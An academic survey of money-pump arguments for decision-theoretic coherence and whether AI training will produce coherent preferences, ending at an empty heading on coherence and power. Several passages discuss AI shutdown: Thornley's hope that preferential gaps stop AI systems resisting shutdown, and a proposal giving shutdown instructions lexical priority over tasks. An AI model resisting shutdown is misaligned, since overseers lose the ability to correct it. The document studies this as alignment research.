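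When the two kinds of evening aren't equally common, the contract needs some randomness. If three evenings in four start with anchovy, always giving way lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if he gives way on only a third of those evenings, chosen at random, they eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind would gain by committing itself to more complete preferences.

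Thornley answered in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the vetoes, not the gaps. He proposed the Caprice Rule, which says that an agent should reject a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. The rule excludes only the first of John and David's four plans, so they escape the loss without a contract and can still follow any of the other three.

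Wentworth replied that the Caprice Rule requires knowing which trades will come, while real agents often have to accept or refuse an offer without knowing what comes next. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain offers by treating each choice as a lottery over its possible outcomes. An agent that is aware of a better lottery won't choose the worse one, and an agent that is unaware of it won't notice its mistake, so the mistake gives it no motive to change its preferences.

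Someone with more foresight, such as a developer, might instead complete the agent's preferences in advance, but this doesn't always help. Suppose an agent that doesn't look ahead has to choose between the egg and the album. With probability one half, taking the album would lead to a later offer of the egg plus a dollar. Otherwise, taking the egg would lead to a later offer of the album plus a dollar. If the agent takes the egg with probability p, its chance of missing a better version of what it took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half for every p. Making the agent prefer the egg or the album therefore doesn't change that chance. The developer can reduce it only by knowing which kind of opportunity is more common.

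Wentworth also noticed that in each of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and completing its preferences. Thornley conceded that this remains a problem for his purposes. He hopes that AI systems with the right gaps would not resist shutdown, and an agent that doesn't mind losing its gaps might lose them. The concession matters less for the question of what rationality requires, because an agent that plans ahead is free to complete its preferences but its goals give it no reason to.

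Completing the trust's preferences would also mean changing what it wants. If the timber company cares only about profit, it can rank any two certain outcomes by their profits. The trust cares about both trees and the safety of firefighters, so to satisfy completeness it would have to decide how much risk to a firefighter it would accept to save a given number of trees. A norm that requires this decision adds to the trust's goals instead of only governing how it pursues them.

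### What depends on completeness

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences may have gaps. The money pump against circular preferences doesn't need this assumption, because every step in the circle is a strict preference.

The academic described earlier prefers the full professorship A to B and B to C but cannot rank A against C. Someone with circular preferences had to accept the upfront pump's final offer to swap A for C. This academic may keep A, so the dean can no longer rely on the earlier steps. Gustafsson's case against these preferences is therefore only as strong as his case for completeness.

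The dean could try to exploit the gap directly by announcing three trades in advance. The academic may swap A for C for free, then pay a dollar to swap C for B, and then pay another dollar to swap B for A. Each trade is acceptable, but together they cost two dollars. Petersen's rule prevents this. The academic compares the four possible results in advance, discards C because B at a cost of one dollar is better, discards B because A is better, discards A with two dollars less, and keeps A.

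Thornley's policy works less well here, because his proof assumed transitive strict preferences. Suppose the academic has carelessly traded down to C and then up to B. They would now rather pay two dollars for A than keep B. But since they gave up A for free, the policy forbids buying it back, so, like the resolute agent, they would have to refuse something they prefer. An academic who plans ahead never gets into this position.

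## Attitudes to risk

The two remaining axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, independence and continuity, concern lotteries and together limit how cautious a rational agent may be, though less than people often suppose. Someone who turns down a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100 passes up an average gain of $50. Stefánsson notes in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that this seems rational if the loss would hurt more than the win would please. If losing $100 would lower their utility by 10 and winning $200 would raise it by 8, the toss would lower their expected utility by 1, so they should refuse it under expected utility theory.

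This is risk aversion over money, which the theory allows, though it forbids risk aversion over utility. If the toss would raise an agent's utility by 20 or lower it by 10, the agent has to accept despite the uncertainty. An observer can't tell from a single refusal which kind of risk aversion an agent has, because von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from choices between lotteries. If an agent turns down the toss, their method assigns it utilities that make the toss a bad bet. To find a violation, an observer needs several choices that no single set of utilities fits.

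### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais described choices of this kind in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each lottery pays as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Likelier prize | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Larger prize | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

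Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. If these people maximise expected utility, their first preference implies that 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so 0.11 > 0.10v. Their second implies that 0.10v > 0.11. No value of v satisfies both, so the declining value of extra money can't explain the pattern.

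The pattern violates independence because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same whichever option the agent chooses. On the other 11 tickets, both pairs offer a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Independence requires the agent to base both choices on this comparison alone.

People who choose this way usually explain that the sure million removes the risk of getting nothing, whereas in the second pair they will probably get nothing anyway. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes two experiments that Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968. In each, about 40 percent of the subjects showed the pattern, but when MacCrimmon asked which of two prepared arguments was more logical, 80 percent in one experiment and 50 percent in the other picked the argument for the pattern. Buchak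 adds that people tend to keep these preferences, but not intransitive ones, after hearing the case against them.

That is some evidence that people endorse the pattern, but they may have other motives. James Joyce attributes the pattern to an exaggerated fear of losses relative to whatever people regard as their starting point. Both he and Buchak consider that fear irrational. Adam Oliver studied 38 people's choices using health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen people showed the pattern, and seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mix of both.

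### Giving more weight to the worst cases

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, defends the pattern as rational and proposes a rule that permits it, risk-weighted expected utility. Number a lottery's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let Pₖ be the chance of getting outcome k or better. The lottery's value is then

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives the gains less weight, and the total equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery.

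Suppose r(p) = p², and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5. The sure million is worth 1. The mixed gamble gives a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 ≈ 0.985. A 0.10 chance of $5 million alone is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015, and a 0.11 chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. The agent therefore prefers the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, as Allais described. The same holds for any utility of $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99.

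Utility and caution are separate attitudes in this theory. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak measures utilities by the trade-offs an agent makes between outcomes when the order of good and bad events stays fixed. She measures the risk function r by how much the agent cares about what happens in the better events. Because the two are measured separately, risk aversion over utility has a definite meaning.

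Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that ordinary expected utility can accommodate all the same preferences if the description of each outcome includes the lottery it came from. In this example, the new utilities in the mixed gamble would be 0.15 for winning $5 million and 1.09 for winning $1 million. Averaging these with the ordinary probabilities again gives 0.985. Buchak objects that such numbers don't measure anything the agent recognisably wants. Subtracting 1.5 from all the original utilities leaves the agent's choices the same, but it changes the new utilities to 0 for $5 million and −0.55 for $1 million, which reverses their order.

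Pettigrew also argues from accuracy. Suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take a certain utility of 50. The coin is fair, and each bet yields 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. With r(p) = p², the agent values the options at 25, 25 and 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors of these values total 6,250, while those of the expected utilities, which are all 50, total 5,000. Buchak answers that an option's value is not a forecast of how it will turn out. The agent needs a ranking of its options, and its choice of the certain 50 is not dominated.

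A more awkward problem is that applying the rule requires specifying where the uncertainty ends. A million dollars is a gamble, because it may lead to a happy life or an unhappy one. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg gave the three prizes average utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a bell-shaped spread. If the standard deviation was 0.2 or more, no rule of the form r(p) = pˣ produced the Allais pattern. Buchak replies that the spread is lopsided, since a million mainly makes the worst lives less likely, and that people in thought experiments treat the prizes as final. *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) identifies technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

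The same feature makes the agent's caution depend on how many gambles it considers together. If each dollar added one unit of utility, the agent would value the toss for $200 or −$100 at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 and refuse it. But it would value a hundred such tosses together at about $4,150, because they are very unlikely to lose money overall. An agent that treated its whole life as one decision would therefore usually treat small, independent risks much as an expected utility maximiser does.

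### Paying to have an option removed

Suppose now that the agent draws its ticket in stages. It has an 89 percent chance of receiving $1 million. Otherwise it must choose between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, the agent prefers the plan to play safe, because that plan guarantees $1 million, worth 1, while the plan to gamble amounts to the mixed gamble, worth 0.985.

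If the agent reaches the choice, the 89 percent outcome has been ruled out. The gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 1.5 ≈ 1.24 and the safe option is worth 1, so the agent will gamble. If it foresees this, it will pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than about 0.015 to have the gamble removed in advance. It then has a million minus the fee, although it could have had the whole million by refusing to pay and later refusing to gamble.

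The agent has three possible replies, which the table compares for a fee of 0.005:

| Reply | What the agent gets | Value by Buchak's rule, beforehand | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A million minus the fee | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Keep to the plan | A million | 1 | 1 |
| Give up the risk attitude | The mixed gamble | 0.985 | 1.04 |

The cautious agent could end the conflict by giving up its attitude to risk and maximising expected utility. It would then value the 89 percent chance of $1 million at 0.89 whichever plan it adopted, so losing that chance would never reverse its preference. With these utilities, it would gamble both before and after the draw. But by its current standards, this is the worst of the three results, so the fee gives it no reason to change its attitude to risk. It could also keep the $1 million without paying the fee if it came to value $5 million at less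 than 1.1, but then it would have changed what it wants.

Keeping to the plan looks best beforehand, but when the time comes, the agent has to choose an option worth 1 over one worth 1.24. Gustafsson considers this just as irrational as it is with circular preferences.

Buchak argues that neither paying the fee nor keeping to the plan of refusing it and later playing safe is irrational, and doesn't choose between them. If a person is a series of momentary selves, each deciding only for itself, no self can choose the whole plan. Two people in the same position would also end up paying, and most game theorists would call that unfortunate rather than irrational. If a person is instead one agent extended over time, that agent can choose the whole plan and should carry it out. Rachael Briggs had objected that the free million is available because the agent can perform each step that leads to it.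 Buchak replies that nobody can consistently treat later choices as fixed when deciding and as open when criticising the decision.

In a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) suggests that Buchak's theory may be too permissive if agents predict their later choices, since it then allows sequences of acts that leave them worse off whatever happens. This worry seems right for an agent that can make and keep plans, because such an agent gains nothing by accepting the loss.

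Planning also protects an agent from a simpler money pump. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to its money considers a ticket with a 30 percent chance of paying $1. It would pay at most 9 cents for the ticket and would sell one for no less than 51 cents. If one bookmaker sells the ticket for 10 cents and another will buy it for 50, the agent will reject both offers if it considers them separately, and miss a guaranteed gain of 40 cents. Buchak points out that an agent that knows about both offers will evaluate them together and accept both.

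### Gustafsson's argument for independence

The staged choice is an example of the Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The pump works on any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers a chance of Y to the same chance of X, with the rest of the lottery unchanged. The agent starts with the chance of Y and knows that, if the chance comes up, it will be able to swap Y for X. Since it would swap, it pays beforehand to remove that option.

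The exploiter can use this pump only if it knows whether the agent prefers a certain million to the 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Gustafsson has another pump that works on any agent with the Allais pattern. Suppose the agent gets the likelier prize if a coin lands heads and the mixed gamble if it lands tails. It can then pay a dollar to swap the likelier prize for the larger one, or the mixed gamble for the sure million. If a dollar is too little to change its preferences, it prefers to swap in both cases.

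Judged before the toss, though, a plan to swap gains nothing. An agent that never swaps has a 50 percent chance of a million, a 5 percent chance of $5 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing. An agent that always swaps has the same chances and a dollar less. So the agent will pay 50 cents before the toss to prevent itself from swapping, even though it could refuse every offer for free. The argument assumes that the same chances of the same prizes are worse with less money, but Buchak's rule also implies this.

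Gustafsson uses the same method against a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they prefer known odds. Suppose a coin toss gives them the "red or yellow" bet after heads and the black bet after tails. Their chance of winning is then one half, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, and it would still be one half if they paid to swap for the bet they prefer whichever way the coin landed.

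These pumps establish a weaker condition than the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose the trust prefers the whole forest to half of it, but considers a 10 percent chance of either equally good. This violates the axiom, but the Independence Money Pump doesn't work because the trust's preferences are never reversed. Gustafsson therefore makes the whole forest slightly worse, say by removing one tree. The trust still prefers this reduced forest to half the forest. But it considers a 10 percent chance of the reduced forest worse than a 10 percent chance of the whole forest and so, by transitivity, worse than a 10 percent chance of half. Its preferences are now reversed, so the pump works. The full argument also relies on completeness.

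An agent that violates independence is also harder to exploit than one with circular preferences. *Money pumping* calls the pump against such an agent "weak" because each round uses up a lottery. A dealer can lead the academic round the circle of contracts again at once, but has to wait for another draw to exploit the cautious agent again. The post's author grants, in reply to a comment, that someone made nervous by uncertainty may be buying relief from worry. If so, the outcomes differ in a way the agent cares about, and its preferences may not violate independence.

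The dispute over the independence axiom partly depends on whether caution is a goal or a way of pursuing goals. Buchak treats it as a way of pursuing goals, so it can be criticized as a bad way to do so. If caution is instead a goal, in that an agent wants the worst possible outcome of its choices to be fairly good, the axiom restricts what the agent may want.

### Priorities that nothing can outweigh

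Continuity rules out a more extreme kind of caution. Suppose the trust puts firefighters' lives first and uses trees only to break ties. It would rather lose the whole forest than add any chance, however small, of a firefighter's death. This is called lexical priority, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Such preferences can satisfy the other three axioms.

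Gustafsson found no true money pump against them. If an insurer offers to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a death in exchange for ten acres of forest, the trust will accept. It will also give up ten acres to remove a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. The trust keeps giving up ten acres as the chance shrinks towards zero, which Gustafsson calls arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. But the trust always gets something it values more than the acres. He grants that the principle this argument needs may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps.

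Gustafsson gives a mirror-image case for agents that put some great good above everything else, such as an agent that would pay a fixed sum for any chance of eternal life, however small. This might be reasonable if the agent values eternal life infinitely more than money, but Gustafsson replies that it should then pay any finite sum for that chance, which seems fanatical. That may be a good reason not to value anything in this way, but it is a judgement about the agent's goals, since each trade is good by the agent's own standards.

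Some AI researchers want machines to have such priorities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a robot that helps a person with a task and should shut down when told to. If the robot adds the value of obeying to the value of the task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. The paper therefore gives the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task, which means giving up continuity (the Archimedean property). It suggests that developers' standing instructions to a language model could likewise take priority over users' requests.

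If the value of the task has an upper limit, a large finite bonus for obeying has nearly the same effect as a strict priority, without violating any axiom. Suppose the task is worth at most 100 and obeying is worth a million. The robot will never choose to disobey with certainty, but it will accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of disobeying for the sake of the task. A robot with a strict priority would accept no added chance. But almost anything it does might slightly change the chance that it misses or misreads an instruction, so it could spend all its time checking for instructions instead of doing the task. In the discussion under *Money pumping*, the post's author observes that a continuous theory can generally imitate a discontinuous one in virtually all circumstances. The remaining difference is in how the robot treats very small chances, which is where a strict priority is most likely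 to stop it from being useful.

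## Which of these properties training should produce

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, but some AI researchers use them to predict how machines will behave. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that systems that improve themselves will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), which accompanies a talk by Omohundro, explains this by arguing that any agent must act as if it maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by conditionalisation to avoid being exploited by others.

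The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. An agent with circular preferences among three cities, for example, might spend $150 on taxis and end up where it started. Removing this habit requires no knowledge of decision theory. The agent or its programmers may notice the bill, or a training process that rewards saving money may reinforce other behaviour. Yudkowsky therefore expects strong enough optimisation to remove any wasteful behaviour that has an easy alternative.

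He doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. He predicts that people won't be able to name in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimised system. If a person can identify a flaw in the system, the system probably can too, and a flaw big enough for people to care about is probably worth fixing. He warns that no plan for building AI safely should depend on this prediction.

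Incoherent choices can waste resources even when nobody exploits them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten dialysis machines, he saves one person instead of thirty. Unless some options are too big for his budget, his choices must fit a constant price per life, or he could save more people by moving money around. Robert's case is a better model of how incoherence could hurt an AI system than the academic's, because nearly every capable system has to divide limited time or money among tasks, and few will be offered a series of contracts like the dean's.

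### Why avoiding exploitation may not be worth the cost

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) splits the argument into three premises and rejects each of them: that agents that violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that it is useful to know that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility.

The premise about the axioms fails because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An AI system that violated continuity would not necessarily be easy to cheat, either. Suppose a system treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and a swindler offers to prevent it for £100. The system would have to compare this offer with other ways to spend £100 on preventing such suffering. Since the swindler is probably lying, paying him is almost certainly not the best option.

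EJT rejects the same premise because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it turned down. Letting options that are no longer available break ties may be irrational, as Gustafsson claims, but it never leaves a system worse off, so a developer who wants a capable system has no reason to train the habit out. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his own purpose, modelling how AI systems behave. He takes Thornley to be asking whether they will actually decide by maximising expected utility.

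Bales mainly disputes the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, since some very successful institutions don't. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face fierce competition and still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits these cyclic preferences or because voting has other advantages.

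Anyone who could run a money pump on an AI system would often find it easier to lie to the system, threaten it, or use better knowledge of the market against it, and coherent preferences don't protect it from any of these.

Training a system to be coherent also takes effort that could have gone into teaching it about financial markets, which might save it more money than coherence would. Exact maximisation over finely described possibilities is computationally intractable, though a system might approximate it. Greater intelligence may also make coherence harder. Bales cites the observation that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict.

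An AI system with circular preferences may not want to remove them when it designs its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without circular preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse.

The remaining premise fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. To predict anything, we have to add assumptions about what the system wants, and Bales wonders whether the predictions would come mostly from those assumptions. He keeps a weaker version of the argument, that development pushes AI systems towards coherence, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

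### A pressure of unknown strength

Katja Grace defended a similar claim in 2021 for AI Impacts, in reply to Rohin Shah. Shah's twitching creature shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but Grace argues that coherence can make some behaviours more likely. Incoherent agents may have reason to reform themselves, their designers may have reason to make them more coherent, and training may make them more coherent too. Coherent agents may also have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones.

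This pressure depends on the agent's actual preferences, even if its behaviour looks consistent from outside. In Grace's example, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one for $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. A program that wanted exactly these purchases would have no reason to change, but one that wanted good gym access and low costs for its user, and weighed them differently in each comparison, would have a reason to settle on one weighting.

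Grace expects such reforms to make an agent less wasteful without changing it much. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. Grace thinks the pressure favours goal-directed behaviour because the reformed agent would pursue roughly its old goals more effectively.

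Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still make the choices Allais described. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing resembling preferences, although its makers might still correct behaviour that conflicts with their own preferences.

### When training removes a violation

Developers have more control over training than over the other sources of pressure, and a simple model shows when it will work. Suppose training runs a system on many tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the system to raise its average score. Let q be the share of tasks in which some violation affects what the system does, and L the number of points it loses each time. Let c be the average number of points per task that a repair would cost, for example by taking up capacity that the system uses for other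 things. The repair raises the average score only if qL > c, and training also has to be able to reach it through the adjustments it makes. We should therefore expect training to remove a violation when:

1. the training tasks bring it out;
2. it lowers the score;
3. some change that training can reach would fix it;
4. the fix costs less than it saves.

Yudkowsky himself lists similar loopholes on Arbital. Optimisation might overlook a particular flaw, the flaw might do no damage, or the repair might take too much computing power. He adds that a system able to modify itself may later repair a flaw its training missed.

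The forecaster that gave both fire and no fire a probability of 0.6 received a penalty 0.02 higher than if it had given each 0.5. If one training question in a hundred covers both outcomes, fixing this flaw lowers the average penalty by 0.0002. A fix that raised the average penalty on other questions by 0.001 would increase the penalty overall, so training would leave the flaw in place.

The training score measures success by the developer's standards, and the agent may care about something else. If the academic with circular preferences were a machine scored in training only on its published papers, losing $60 to the dean would not affect its training. Training can also remove a trait because the developer's score penalises it, even if the trait does no harm by the agent's own standards.

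### Applying the conditions to each norm

Training that scores forecasts by squared error penalises credences that break the probability laws, provided that its questions cover the claims whose credences conflict. The trust's credences of 0.6 in fire and 0.5 in no fire receive a penalty 0.005 higher than the nearest coherent pair would, whether or not there is a fire. This extra penalty grows with the square of the discrepancy, so if the two credences added up to 1.02 instead of 1.1, it would be only 0.0002. Training should therefore remove large inconsistencies first and may never remove the smallest ones, particularly among large sets of logically related claims, where coherence takes a lot of computation.

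Whether training produces conditionalisation depends on when the forecasts are scored. If training scores forecasts made on 1 June and again on 1 July, the best forecasts on both dates match the actual frequencies of fires. A system that gives these forecasts conditionalises, because the frequencies themselves are related in the way conditionalisation requires. If training scores only the July forecasts, the June credences can be anything, and nothing in training makes the July forecasts follow from them by conditionalisation.

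Calibration is probably the easiest of these properties to produce, because the repair can be as simple as replacing every "0.8" with "0.6". But the score has to depend on the exact numbers. If training scores a system only on whether it hires a fire crew at one fixed price, credences of 0.6 and 0.9 may lead to the same decision and get the same score. Varying the price from task to task would reveal which credences are exaggerated.

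Training can remove circular preferences without a money pump. Suppose a system chooses between pairs of contracts, and the developer's score is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it loses two points whenever it has to choose between A and C. Unless all the scores are equal, any circle must include at least one preference for a lower-scoring option, because scores that rise at one step must fall at another. If the scores are all equal, the circle would show up only if a dealer charged the system for each trade, and training may not include a dealer.

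Training on scores also tends to remove preferential gaps, for a reason unrelated to exploitation. Suppose the Fabergé egg and the wedding album each score 10. A system with a gap between them can pick either without penalty. But if the egg plus a dollar scores 11 and the system still picks the album half the time, it loses half a point on average. Training that includes this comparison will push the system to choose the egg plus a dollar every time, as if it had no gap. To preserve gaps, a developer would have to leave such comparisons out or score both choices equally. Yudkowsky thinks that building a deliberately incoherent system might be possible but difficult, because training and the system's own attempts to improve itself would both push it toward coherence.

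Whether training favours independence depends crucially on how the developer combines scores from different tasks. Training that maximises the average score discourages caution about the score itself. If each of Allais's prizes is scored at its worth to the cautious agent, the mixed gamble has a higher average score than the sure million, so training with enough repetitions will favour the gamble. Scoring the system on its worst results will instead favour caution. An AI system's attitude to risk may therefore be evidence of how its developer measured success, but little evidence of how rational the system is.

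Training provides little evidence about the choices for which continuity matters, because they involve very small probabilities. A million training tasks will almost certainly not include an accident that happens once in a trillion. If protecting against the accident lowers the system's score in every task and the benefit never appears, training may teach the system to stop doing it. This can be a mistake when the accident is rare but not that improbable. Even if an accident is bad enough to justify protection, a 1 in 1,000 chance per task leaves about a 90 percent chance that it never happens in a hundred tasks.

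### What a competent system must know

Another approach is to assume that training has succeeded and ask what a system must be like to do its tasks well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that can pursue many different goals. It considers environments with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

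A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A system has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions given a goal and what has happened so far, then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, where

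|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A researcher can recover a system's probabilities by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and the door opens half the time. Before it starts, the robot must commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. When k is 20, the robot should commit to more than 20, and when k is 80, it should commit to at most 80. A competent robot will switch somewhere near 50, which shows that it treats the door as opening about half the time. The researcher only needs to know which commitment the robot would make for each value of k, and doesn't have to look inside it.

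For a transition probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is √[0.5/(100 × 0.9)] ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Other values give:

| Transition probability | Depth | Failure rate | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The length of a system's goals matters more than a low failure rate. A system with only half the best possible chance of success must still have learned a good deal about its environment if its goals are long enough. However, for a transition that happens 1 percent of the time, the error in what it has learned can be larger than the probability itself. A system can therefore be competent in this sense and know almost nothing about rare events, including rare disasters.

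Systems that pursue only immediate goals are exempt. If the goal is to reach a certain state on the next step, the system only needs to know which action is most likely to get there. The same action is best whether the two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such goals isn't enough to derive useful limits on the transition probabilities. For the long either-or goals, the best choice also depends on how large a probability is.

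The proof assumes that the system sees the complete state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. It also requires a limited failure rate on every goal in the set, which real systems may not achieve. In an experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, which matches the theorem.

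Unlike Savage's theorem, this result assumes no axioms about preference. Savage's method can fit probabilities and utilities to an agent that acts at random, and those probabilities need not match anything in the world. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities, so their theorem is about what the system has learned, not just how an observer could describe it.

### Average performance and partial information

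*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good average performance and allows for systems that choose partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. In each test, the system bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is the proportional shortfall from the best possible chance of winning. If the best bet wins 80 percent of the time and the system wins 76 percent, its regret is 1 − 0.76/0.80 = 0.05.

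The margin m of a test is the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. A system that makes the worse bet with probability w therefore gives up 2mw of its chance of winning, so its regret is

2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.3, the regret is 0.75w, and wider margins increase the regret from a wrong bet. So if a system's average regret over all tests is 0.05, wrong bets on tests with a margin of at least 0.3 can make up at most 0.05/0.75 ≈ 6.7 percent of all tests. If only half of the tests have margins that wide, the system could be wrong on up to 13.3 percent of that half.

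When a system sees only part of its surroundings, it also needs memory to bet well. Suppose the sky on 1 July looks the same whatever June was like, but the chance of a fire is 80 percent after a dry June and 20 percent after a wet one. A system that remembers nothing about June can't adapt its bet, so if dry and wet Junes are equally common, its average regret will be 0.375 however it bets. Any system that does much better must have kept some record of June's weather.

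Simple bets still reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half, since a system should bet on the event at either 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by letting the system choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known chances of winning, much as the red part of the dial measured the trust's probability for a fire. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the mean squared error is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, that bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of 15 percentage points.

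### What competence leaves open

These theorems show that capable systems must have certain information, but only where their tasks test it. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. A system that has learned to send fire crews to the right places may have no usable probabilities about elections. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model of the world, not that the system plans with it. The theorem also doesn't show that the system's stated probabilities will match the model.

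The theorems don't require exact coherence. For two complementary events that each have a true probability of 0.5, an error limit of 7.5 percentage points would allow estimates of 0.57 for both. Nayebi proves that even an exact model of each action's probable results generally can't determine what would have happened in a particular case if the system had acted differently. A judge who cares whether bail caused a particular rearrest would need more than such a model.

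The theorems also don't establish what the system itself wants, because in both cases someone else assigns the goals. The trust could tell a system to protect the forest, and the timber company could later tell the same system to clear it. Success at both jobs would show that the system understands forests, but not whether it has any goals of its own. It might not rank saving trees against keeping firefighters safe until someone told it how. Competence is therefore a much better reason to expect accurate beliefs about tested matters than to expect complete preferences.

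### Coherence and power

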